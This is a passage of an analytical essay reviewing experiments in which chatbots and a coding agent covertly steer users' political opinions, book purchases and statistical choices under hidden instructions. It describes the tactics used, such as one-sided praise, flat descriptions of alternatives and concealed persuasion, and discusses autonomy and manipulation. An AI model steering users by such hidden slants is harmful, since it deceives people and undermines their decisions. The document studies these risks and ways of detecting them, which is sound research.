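The effects of some hidden arguments also had time to fade. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a hidden argument might have come seven weeks before the survey. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If all the hidden arguments were a month old and only 36% of their effect remained, the original complier effect would have been about 0.19 SD, still only half that of the open conversation. But the complier effect is very uncertain, and if its true value were near the top of its interval, at 0.136 SD, fading could account for the whole remaining gap.

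A later analysis by Velez and colleagues offers more direct evidence. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about 24% of respondents had sent the chatbot a message that gave it an opening to bring up basic income. Among them, the hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.099 SD, with a complier effect of 0.14 SD. With a one-week window, the complier effect was 0.087 SD. Fading seems to explain part of the gap between the hidden arguments and the open conversation, since more recent openings went with larger effects, but even the recent arguments had only about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and the people in it were not a randomly chosen subset. However, the hidden instruction did not change how many openings people gave the chatbot, which makes the comparison between groups more trustworthy.

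The researchers also tested whether people who encountered more arguments changed their opinions more. They predicted how many openings each person would provide by replaying that person's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction. People in the top third of predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those in the bottom third. The effect on opinions did not rise with predicted openings, which Velez and colleagues take as evidence that more exposure did not persuade people more.

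This test is too imprecise to support a strong conclusion. If each persuasive conversation had the same effect, the overall result would imply about 0.028 SD per conversation. The top third should then have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The estimated slope was −0.003, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038, so the data are consistent with repetition adding nothing and also with each conversation adding the same amount, about 0.028 SD.

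### Hidden slant on an assigned topic

Secrecy does not seem to explain why the arguments had so little effect. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues ran a nine-day pilot in which they assigned people a paid task about social media. One randomly chosen group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other group's chatbot gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved people 0.17 SD toward its position, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income.

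The shift was still 0.10 SD three weeks later and had largely disappeared by the ninth week after the pilot. One factual belief recovered more slowly, and eight weeks later people who had used the slanted version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The researchers did not preregister the pilot, and attitudes about social media may be easier to change than attitudes about basic income. The pilot's instruction also let the chatbot argue at length, so guaranteed exposure is not the only reason the two results differ.

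In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found larger shifts in a smaller experiment. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing money among four public services, then discuss the plan with a chatbot with a secret liberal bias, a secret conservative bias or neither. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats moved 5.5% of the budget toward veterans' services and took a similar amount from education. Participants who recognized the bias were not clearly less affected by it, although the researchers could not randomize who recognized it. Nearly half of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, inviting influence that people in the basic-income trial seldom asked for.

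The models in the basic-income trial could also persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues assigned each of 1,000 people a single conversation about basic income or an unrelated topic. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. A more capable model might have made better use of each chance to persuade, but neither model could make users spend longer on a subject they had not raised.

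### What users noticed

At the end of the trial, people in the hidden-persuasion group agreed somewhat more strongly than users of the unmodified chatbot that the platform was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD) or recommend it (0.11 SD). All four differences were only just significant after correction for the number of questions, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

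Perceived persuasion rose by an average of 0.13 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to about one person in eight giving a rating one point higher and nobody else changing. The ratings don't show whether people who gave higher ratings knew what the chatbot was promoting. Some may have worked it out from the weekly surveys, which repeatedly asked for their views on basic income. Participants rated the open conversation far higher on both questions, by 1.55 SD for trying to persuade and 1.28 SD for bias, so most of the hidden persuasion apparently went unnoticed.

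If the instruction raised suspicion only among people who encountered an argument, it raised their suspicion by about 0.25 SD (0.128/0.51). It shifted the same people's opinions by 0.07 SD. A company trying this would therefore have made some users suspicious while changing their politics very little.

Hidden persuasion did not measurably change actual use. People in the hidden-persuasion group sent about four fewer messages over the eight weeks, with a margin of error from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. But the weekly payment may have kept dissatisfied users active. Trust in the platform also did not differ detectably between the groups.

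The researchers tested whether a more forceful instruction would put users off. They took 437 real messages to which the chatbot had replied with a mention of basic income, and generated a second reply to each using the more forceful instruction from the open conversation. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, scored the new replies 0.41 SD lower than the originals. Where the new replies mentioned basic income, the gap was 0.76 SD. These scores are a model's predictions, not users' ratings, but they suggest that a company would have to make its chatbot less appealing to persuade people more strongly.

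### Exposure as a limit on influence

Political scientists have long divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They found that chatbots and campaign advertisements were about equally persuasive once people encountered them. They estimated that, including the cost of reaching voters, chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But they concluded that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily, because few voters will start a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

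AI has since improved at the second step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers. The first step has not become easier to the same degree. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

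Campaigns ran into this problem in the 2026 American midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that used an AI chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters contacted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 conversations of at least an hour.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated campaign advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is poor evidence about whether the advertising worked, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an error of that size could easily hide a one-point shift toward Republicans.

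The low reply rate matters less to a company that runs a popular assistant, because it already has its users' attention and only needs them to raise a relevant subject. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of American conversations on its Claude app in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. On the basic-income platform, about 0.7% of conversations during the treatment period were about the midterms.

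Those rates can rise quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on the app were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as where candidates stood. But in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding. Voters tend to know less about these contests, so they would have less other information to weigh against a slanted answer. A chatbot with a hidden instruction would also not need to wait for a passing reference to money or jobs, because the user would already have asked for help deciding.

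The basic-income trial averaged its effects over eight weeks of mostly non-political conversation. It shows that a company would gain little by inserting political remarks into such conversations. It provides much less evidence about the effect of an assistant slanting its answers when millions of people ask how to vote during the same few days.

### How far the result is reassuring

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may not be able to persuade covertly to the extent many people fear. They suggest that a company could raise politics more often or argue harder, but that users would then be more likely to notice. The ratings of the open conversation support the claim that users would be more likely to notice. But the trial did not test anything between one or two passing sentences and an openly persuasive conversation, so it cannot show how quickly suspicion would rise as the hidden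 arguments became longer or more frequent.

Several features of the trial probably made persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. Basic income is a low-profile issue, many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas. People's views on abortion or a presidential candidate would be harder to change. The payments, the digest story and the conversation starters also created more chances to persuade than an ordinary assistant would have.

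Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the treatment, and the warning about persuasive information may have made them wary. The models also had no special training in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training methods could make a model up to 51% more persuasive in conversations people had agreed to have. If brief hidden remarks improved as much, the effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD, which is still small. Training a model to find more openings, or to argue without naming the policy, might increase the effect of hidden persuasion more, but neither study tested this.

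The trial also does not show how long the effect lasted. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. This saved money on measuring an effect that would probably have been undetectable by then, but they also did not find out how much of the open conversation's effect remained.

A company that wanted to help one side would push everyone toward it, including people who already agreed. The trial doesn't show whether hidden arguments would make those people more committed or more likely to vote, because everyone in the hidden-persuasion group, except the few who began neutral, received arguments against their own position.

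Pushing everyone the same way would also be easier for outsiders to detect. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. If a chatbot raised a subject in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, a sample of 100 conversations would include the subject at least once about 97% of the time, since 0.966¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03. Auditors would need many more to distinguish the effect of an instruction from the model's usual behavior, but they can generate thousands of test conversations cheaply. An instruction that depended on each user's opinions would be harder to find, because test accounts with no history might never trigger it, and accounts with different histories would receive arguments for opposite sides.

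## Shoppers and analysts who did not recognize the steering

The hidden arguments about basic income had little effect partly because few conversations gave the chatbot a chance to make them. With a shopping assistant or a coding agent, the user is already asking for help with the choice the AI is meant to influence. Two 2026 experiments studied this situation. In both, researchers randomly chose which options the AI would favour, recorded what people picked, and then tested separately what they had noticed.

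### Five ways to promote an e-book

Salvi and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one, which they expected to receive. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. A second used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. A third used a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A fourth used the same persuasive chatbot but was warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted title. The last group used a chatbot instructed to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

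| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Change in share keeping the book, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | about 12% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | about 10% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | about −5 points |
| Chat, disclosed persuasion | 55.5% | at least 35% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | about −5 points |

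Three of the figures for reported bias are calculated from a detection score. A person's score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. In the search group, the average score was 2.9%, and people who reported bias were right about 24.4% of the products they named, so about 12% of the group must have reported bias (2.9/24.4). The same division gives about 10% for chat with placement only. In the disclosed group, the average score was 35.1%, so at least that share must have reported bias, because the average cannot exceed the share who did.

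Persuasion raised the share of users choosing sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points over chat with placement only, so it changed the choices of at least 34% of users. Only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if everyone who reported bias had also changed their choice, at least 12% of users ended up with a different book without noticing any bias. The same calculation gives no minimum above zero for concealed persuasion, because the increase there (13.8 points) was smaller than the share who reported bias. It is unlikely, though, that everyone whose choice changed noticed the bias.

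After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but the evidence is thin. Most participants in every condition took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Also, with about 400 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more, and the largest difference it found was 8.4.

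The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 5 points, from only about 35%, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their mind. If everyone who changed their mind had picked a sponsored title, they were nearly one in four of the people who had kept one. But the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only placed the sponsored book first, which had affected their choices little. Some people were therefore probably reacting to the news that the chatbot promoted certain books, rather than correcting a choice they regretted.

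### Why the label did so little

The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the reported standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. Disclosure may have helped somewhat, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book remained far above the 26.8% who did so without persuasion. The comparison is not strictly randomized, because the researchers recruited the disclosed group about two weeks after the undisclosed one.

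The chatbots' tactics suggest why a label is a weak defence. They praised sponsored books lavishly and disparaged the alternatives. They added caveats or lukewarm language to the other books 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored ones, and gave them flat descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare, at 3 points more than for the others. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of the caveats and flat descriptions. This link may not be causal, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to the user. Praise was so common that the analysis could hardly have detected its effect. Still, a label marks only the promoted book, so someone who discounts the praise for it has no fair description of the other four.

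Concealment reduced the choice of sponsored books far more than disclosure did, mainly because chatbots used less persuasion when they were hiding it. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the gap in arguments tailored to the user fell from 65 to 33. These tactics and features of the wording, such as length, statistically accounted for over 90% of the difference between open and concealed persuasion. The results were similar for all five models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

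Choosing a novel takes a few minutes and matters little, so shoppers may not have been paying close attention. Professional analysts should be more careful about a decision they have to justify.

### An analysis with four forks

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) tested 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to expand the programme or end it, and its threshold was a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4%. The analysts had to settle four questions that the data could not answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

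| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time | Comparing levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the programme | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

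Each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. Suppose one farm produces 10 tonnes and gains 6% from the programme, while another produces 90 tonnes and gains 1%. If the farms count equally, the average gain is 3.5%, which meets a 3% threshold. If they are weighted by production, the average is (10 × 6 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.5%, which is below the threshold. Both averages are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether the board cares more about the typical member or the total harvest.

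For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, called its assigned lean. A fifth coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent was instructed to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered, and switch if the data clearly supported the other option. It did not tell participants that its preferences had been assigned. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often did not ask. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked for alternatives.

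### How 86% becomes 72 points

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time. The baseline is 50%, because a lean set by coin flip would match an analyst's own preference half the time even if nobody listened to the agent. This is true even when one option is more popular. If 70% of analysts chose yield per hectare regardless of the lean, analysts would match a lean toward it 70% of the time and a lean away from it 30% of the time, which averages 50%.

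Researchers usually report the difference between the two arms instead. Let a be the share choosing option A when the agent favours A, and b the share choosing A when it favours B. People follow the agent in the first arm with probability a and in the second with probability 1 − b, so with equal weight on the arms,

share following = (a + 1 − b)/2

a − b = 2 × share following − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

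If, for example, 90% of people chose A when the agent favoured A and 18% chose A when it favoured B, the difference would be 72 points. The other 82% in the second group would have followed the agent by choosing B, so the average share following it would be (90% + 82%)/2 = 86%.

If nobody picks an option because the agent is against it, the 72 points mean that 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent's lean by luck, so 86% of all decisions matched it.

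Fifty people are enough to establish an effect of this size. They made 200 decisions, and if those were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 points on either side of 72. But decisions by the same person are probably similar. In the worst case, where each analyst followed the agent every time or not at all, there would be only 50 independent observations. The margin would then be about 19 points, which still puts the effect above 50 points.

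Other results rest on far fewer cases. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, 53 points more than when it agreed. But the agent stated its view first in 77% of decisions, which leaves about 46 in which the analyst had already taken a position. The agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those, so the 60% presumably describes about two dozen decisions. These decisions are good evidence that analysts with prior opinions could still be swayed, but there are too few of them to estimate reliably how often experts in general would switch.

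### The recommendation at the end

The agent's lean had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points (p = 0.069). Because each analyst made only one recommendation, the simple formula puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at about 40 points. The p-value implies that the researchers' own analysis was more precise than that, but an effect of 17 points could still easily have gone undetected. The data are compatible with almost no effect and with one of more than 30 points. The agent's lean also made people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this effect was not significant either (p = 0.110).

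Most analysts already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with when they reached the recommendation, so the agent's opinion had less effect on their choice. The earlier leans may have mattered more. The four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. With at most 50 recommendations, the 82% has a margin of error of around 11 points, and because the analysis was exploratory, it needs repeating. If the result holds up, someone who checked only whether the agent had pushed the final answer would underestimate its influence, which came an hour earlier through the definition of productivity.

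### Late registration and the analysts without an agent

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. They could therefore have seen some of the data before settling on their tests, but that is unlikely to explain the main result, which simply counts how often a choice matched a coin flip. Suppose that all 17 early participants were among the 50 and followed the agent every single time. The other 33 would then still have followed it in

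(0.86 × 50 − 17)/33 ≈ 79%

of decisions, a difference of about 58 points between the arms. Late registration is a greater worry for results close to the significance threshold, where a different test could change the verdict, although the researchers reported those results as not significant.

The researchers had recruited 61 analysts, but 11 chose to work without the agent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Leaving them out does not bias the comparison between leans, because nobody could know the agent's lean before using it. But the 72-point effect describes only analysts who chose to use the agent. If the lean could affect only those analysts, the effect across all 61 would be 72 × 50/61, or about 59 points. The 11 who declined the agent might also have resisted its lean more if they had used it.

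The participants were reasonably well qualified. They had passed a test of causal inference, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and agriculture was new to them. The trial used one task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take sides, so the 86% figure may not apply to a specialist working on a familiar problem.

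### Whether deferring was a mistake

There is a good case that the analysts behaved sensibly. Both options were defensible, so neither choice could be wrong in the ordinary sense. Overreliance is usually defined as accepting advice that turns out to be incorrect, and Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this definition requires a correct answer. Someone with no settled view about how to weight farms has little reason to reject a sound argument from a capable assistant, and can spend the time saved on checking the code.

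The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious methodological or coding flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Given the number of people in each group, those percentages correspond to 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, but the 11 analysts had chosen to work without the agent. If analysts who avoid coding agents tend to be less practised programmers, some of the gap would have appeared anyway. To measure the benefit properly, the researchers would have had to assign the agent at random.

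Delegation can also make work worse. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying data-science expertise thought aloud while using an AI agent for a company's data-science hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often left the task incomplete so they could break the problem down and inspect the agent's output. This is a correlation in a small sample, and weaker analysts may delegate more. Still, it suggests that the low error rate in the farming task depended partly on the agent being good at that task.

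Even a reliable coder has no special authority over what a cooperative should value. Whether each farm should count equally depends partly on the board's aims, so an analyst who defers on it lets the agent decide something that the client should decide. It would often be sensible to tell the board that the answer depends on the weighting and to report both results. Deferring was a reasonable way to pick a starting point, but it was much less reasonable to stop there without mentioning that the conclusion might change. The agent made stopping there easy by arguing only one side. Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), notes that people usually assume experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent does the work.

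In ordinary use there would be no coin flip, and that creates a different problem. Without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose that analysts working alone split evenly on each of the four analytical questions. Two of them would agree on any one question half the time, and on all four about 6% of the time. If both used an agent that always favoured the same options, and each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on one question with probability

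0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

and on all four about 33% of the time, assuming that the decisions were independent. A board that hired two firms to get two opinions would see them agree more than five times as often. It might take the agreement as confirmation, although neither firm would have learned anything that made its choices more likely to be right.

Steering can also push people toward a plainly worse option, so it can't always be defended on the grounds that both options were acceptable. In an experiment published in PNAS in September 2026 and summarized in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people make everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. An adviser with a hidden instruction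 to promote an inferior option shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. The adviser's users had no more warning than the analysts did, but deferring to it meant preferring a worse option.

### Recognizing steering and resisting it

*AI Watchdog* measured recognition and resistance separately to test whether people can protect themselves from manipulation by noticing it. If they can, the remedy would be to help them notice. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at set points. The tactics were flattering the user, pushing a brand, claiming human feelings, giving harmful guidance, and adding something the user had not asked for. Participants could flag a suspicious message, and the researchers recorded whether they then followed the recommendation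 attached to it.

A control group had no help. A separate program, shown as an animated dog, either explained the tactics to the other participants in advance or warned them when it detected one. Each intervention had two versions, one that only asked people to reflect and one that required a response.

In every group the median participant flagged none of the manipulative messages, and 80% of participants never flagged one. But participants who were warned at the time and did not have to respond followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the control group. This was the only intervention that made a significant difference. Participants who had to answer the same warnings in writing followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With about 30 people per group, the trial was too small to show whether writing an answer helped, hurt or did nothing.

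A low flagging rate may understate how often people recognized the tactics, because flagging takes effort and someone busy planning a trip may not bother. A person the dog has just warned has even less reason to report the message. The trial does show that warnings can change behaviour without detectably changing what people report. Some participants may have become more cautious about everything the chatbot recommended. To test this, researchers should also measure how often warnings put people off good advice.

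Other comparisons suggest that recognition alone gives limited protection. Participants flagged 14.0% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human feelings and only 4.0% of the flattering ones, but they followed the recommendations at similar rates, 73.3% and 77.0%. People who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more messages (r = 0.19) but were not detectably less likely to follow the recommendations (r = −0.07). With 150 people, the true value of the second correlation could be as strong as about −0.23, so a modest benefit remains possible. *AI Watchdog* also cites a shopping experiment in which people who correctly identified the steering still frequently chose the promoted option.

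Shoppers in the disclosed group had an average detection score of 35.1%, compared with 17.9% in the undisclosed group, yet more than half still chose a sponsored book. Some may have noticed the promotion but liked the book on its merits, which would not be a failure of resistance. Others may have known that they should discount the chatbot's praise, but not by how much. In the basic-income trial, by contrast, the hidden instruction made people somewhat suspicious but barely changed their opinions.

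A user who has spotted a slant still needs the information the agent left out. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before stating their own. Neither proposal requires the user to notice the slant. Researchers could repeat the same task, have the agent argue both sides for a random half of the analysts, and check whether the 72-point gap between the leans shrinks. Asking for the user's view first might help less than hoped, because analysts often switched after the agent disagreed.

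### What each measure of awareness can show

Salvi and colleagues asked people directly whether they had noticed bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The second question is valuable because it checks the answer to the first. Some people will report bias whatever happens, as about 10% did when the chatbot only placed a book first. If people who miss the persuasion also report bias at that rate, the share who really noticed is

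(0.223 − 0.096)/(1 − 0.096) ≈ 14%

and the rest of the 22.3% were guessing. Those who really noticed would then make up about 63% of the people who reported bias. If they always named the right books and the guessers did no better than people in the placement group, who were right 37.6% of the time, about 77% of the named products should have been sponsored. The actual figure was 80.1%, so the estimate of 14% is plausible. For concealed persuasion, the same formula gives about 6%.

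None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's lean. But the agent argued openly for the options it favored, so they almost certainly noticed that it had preferences. They could also have known that its arguments had persuaded them without guessing that a coin flip had decided which options it favored. Their failure to guess the hidden instruction is therefore weaker evidence of an unnoticed effect than a failure to notice that their choices had changed would be.

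General ratings are even less informative. In the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 86.8% of people in the financial scenarios rated the adviser with a hidden objective helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser and 78.9% for a second misleading adviser that also used established influence tactics. An adviser can help someone understand a decision and still push them toward the wrong answer, so a high rating does not mean that the person did not notice the push.

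Most analysts accurately remembered their decisions, including which measure of productivity they had used. People in the conjuring-trick surveys, by contrast, often failed to notice that someone had reversed their written answers. The analysts' accurate recall rules out one kind of unnoticed effect, but people can remember a choice perfectly and still be wrong about what led them to make it.

Source attribution addresses that question. Of the analysts, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed every lean were as confident in their recommendation as the others. The ownership rating is hard to score as right or wrong because people can make someone else's idea their own after reflection. The rating was also about the recommendation, where the assigned lean had its weakest direct effect. A question such as "Who first suggested weighting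 farms by production?" would be easier to score because researchers could check the answer against the conversation log.

When the researchers asked the trial's participants to explain their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, but participants who didn't mention the agent may still have remembered it. Someone asked to justify using yield per hectare will naturally give reasons for that measure, just as a student might defend a method without mentioning the lecturer who taught it.

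It is also unclear whether analysts who repeated their agent's arguments got them from the agent. There are only so many reasons to prefer an option, and some analysts would have thought of the same ones alone. Researchers could estimate how many by counting how often people who chose an option against their agent's advice gave the arguments that an agent favouring that option would have used. At a follow rate of 86%, only about 28 of the 200 decisions would go against the agent's advice, so this estimate would need a larger trial. Near-verbatim repetition is better evidence of where the words came from, but it still does not show whether the person knew.

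Researchers could test awareness of influence more directly by asking each analyst whether they would have made the same choice if the agent had argued for the other option. On the earlier calculation, the true answer is yes for about 28% of the decisions. Among the trolley participants, 80% claimed that they would have judged the same way without advice. If analysts said yes as often, most of their yes answers would have to be wrong. The researchers would know roughly how many were wrong, but not which ones.

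## When an unnoticed influence violates autonomy

A coin flip determined about seven in ten of the analysts' decisions without their knowing it. Whether they lost any autonomy depends on what autonomy requires, so it can't be inferred from the size of this effect. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, and testing their answers would take different experiments.

### The argument from hidden influence

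The case against unnoticed influence has a simple form:

1. People choose autonomously only if they have control over the reasons they act on.
2. An influence they do not notice bypasses that control, because they cannot weigh or reject what they do not know about.
3. Therefore, an unnoticed influence violates their autonomy.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a prominent defence of this reasoning in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They divide autonomy into competency and authenticity. People have competency when they can think a choice through and act on the result, and authenticity when they would, on reflection, endorse their values and goals as their own. They don't have to reflect on every choice, but they must be able to. People can usually allow for the influences around them, as when a shopper discounts praise from a salesperson who earns commission. They can't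 allow for an influence that is hidden, so it can lead them toward ends they did not choose or make them act for reasons that are not their own.

Their conclusion is about manipulation, which they define more narrowly than an unnoticed effect. The manipulator must intend the influence and exploit some weakness in how the target makes decisions. The target must also be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily even if they try. The shopping chatbot instructed to promote certain books and hide that it was doing so plausibly meets all these conditions. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 probably does not, because there is no sign that OpenAI intended to flatter people into bad decisions.

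Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation damages the process of deciding, so it does some harm even when the result is good. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. A large enough benefit can still justify the harm, for example if manipulating someone is the only way to save their life.

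### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, though his tactic is obvious. In another, an expert in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

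Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether a car salesperson's flattery counts as manipulation depends on whether the buyer is alert enough to see through it. Governments that accept this view might conclude that they should teach people to spot tricks rather than restrain those who use them.

Susser and colleagues reply that people whose guilt trips are obvious have usually tried and failed to hide them. This fits a clumsy salesperson better than the father, who hides nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes another reply, that the manipulator hides the intention rather than the influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither.

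Even if Klenk is right about the word "manipulation", his examples don't refute the argument from hidden influence. The argument is that hidden influence violates autonomy, which can be true even if other things violate it too. The examples show that noticing an influence may not protect people from it. Companion apps that pleaded with users not to leave made many of them angry, but still delayed them. Susser and colleagues themselves accept that a notice is not enough. They say that people would need to know who is manipulating them, how and why to neutralize the manipulation.

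On Klenk's own account, an influence is manipulative if the person exerting it does not care whether their method reveals to others any reasons to do what that person wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls this attitude indifference because "carelessness" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. To apply the account, investigators would study how a company chose a feature, not what users noticed. A chatbot's tone is manipulative if the company would have kept it for its effect on return visits even if it gave users no reason to return. This definition covers a great deal of ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong, but his definition alone therefore cannot identify wrongful manipulation.

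### Harmless influences that nobody notices

A more direct objection to the argument is that people constantly miss influences on them without losing anything that matters. Job applicants dress up for interviews to make an impression that one outfit hardly justifies, and few people would say this violates the interviewer's autonomy. Klenk also mentions a patient who doesn't notice what a nurse is doing during an operation.

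Susser and colleagues can answer that nobody in these cases exploits a weakness. But some influences that could exploit a weakness seem unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a chatbot has to put some option at the top of its answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a job candidate still isn't entitled to shove a rival out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a company that deliberately orders a chatbot's options to exploit a bias can't defend itself by saying that some option had to come first.

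This reply saves the argument by changing it so that the wrong depends on exploitation. Being hidden is then not enough, and the argument needs an account of which influences exploit people. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Massimo Renzo proposes that manipulators use people's own reasoning to stop them from responding properly to their reasons. This distinguishes the accurate algorithm in the moving-dots experiment, which helped people respond to the evidence, from the biased one, which hindered them. It would therefore be more defensible to argue that an unnoticed influence violates autonomy when it makes people worse at responding to their reasons and they can't correct for it because they don't notice it.

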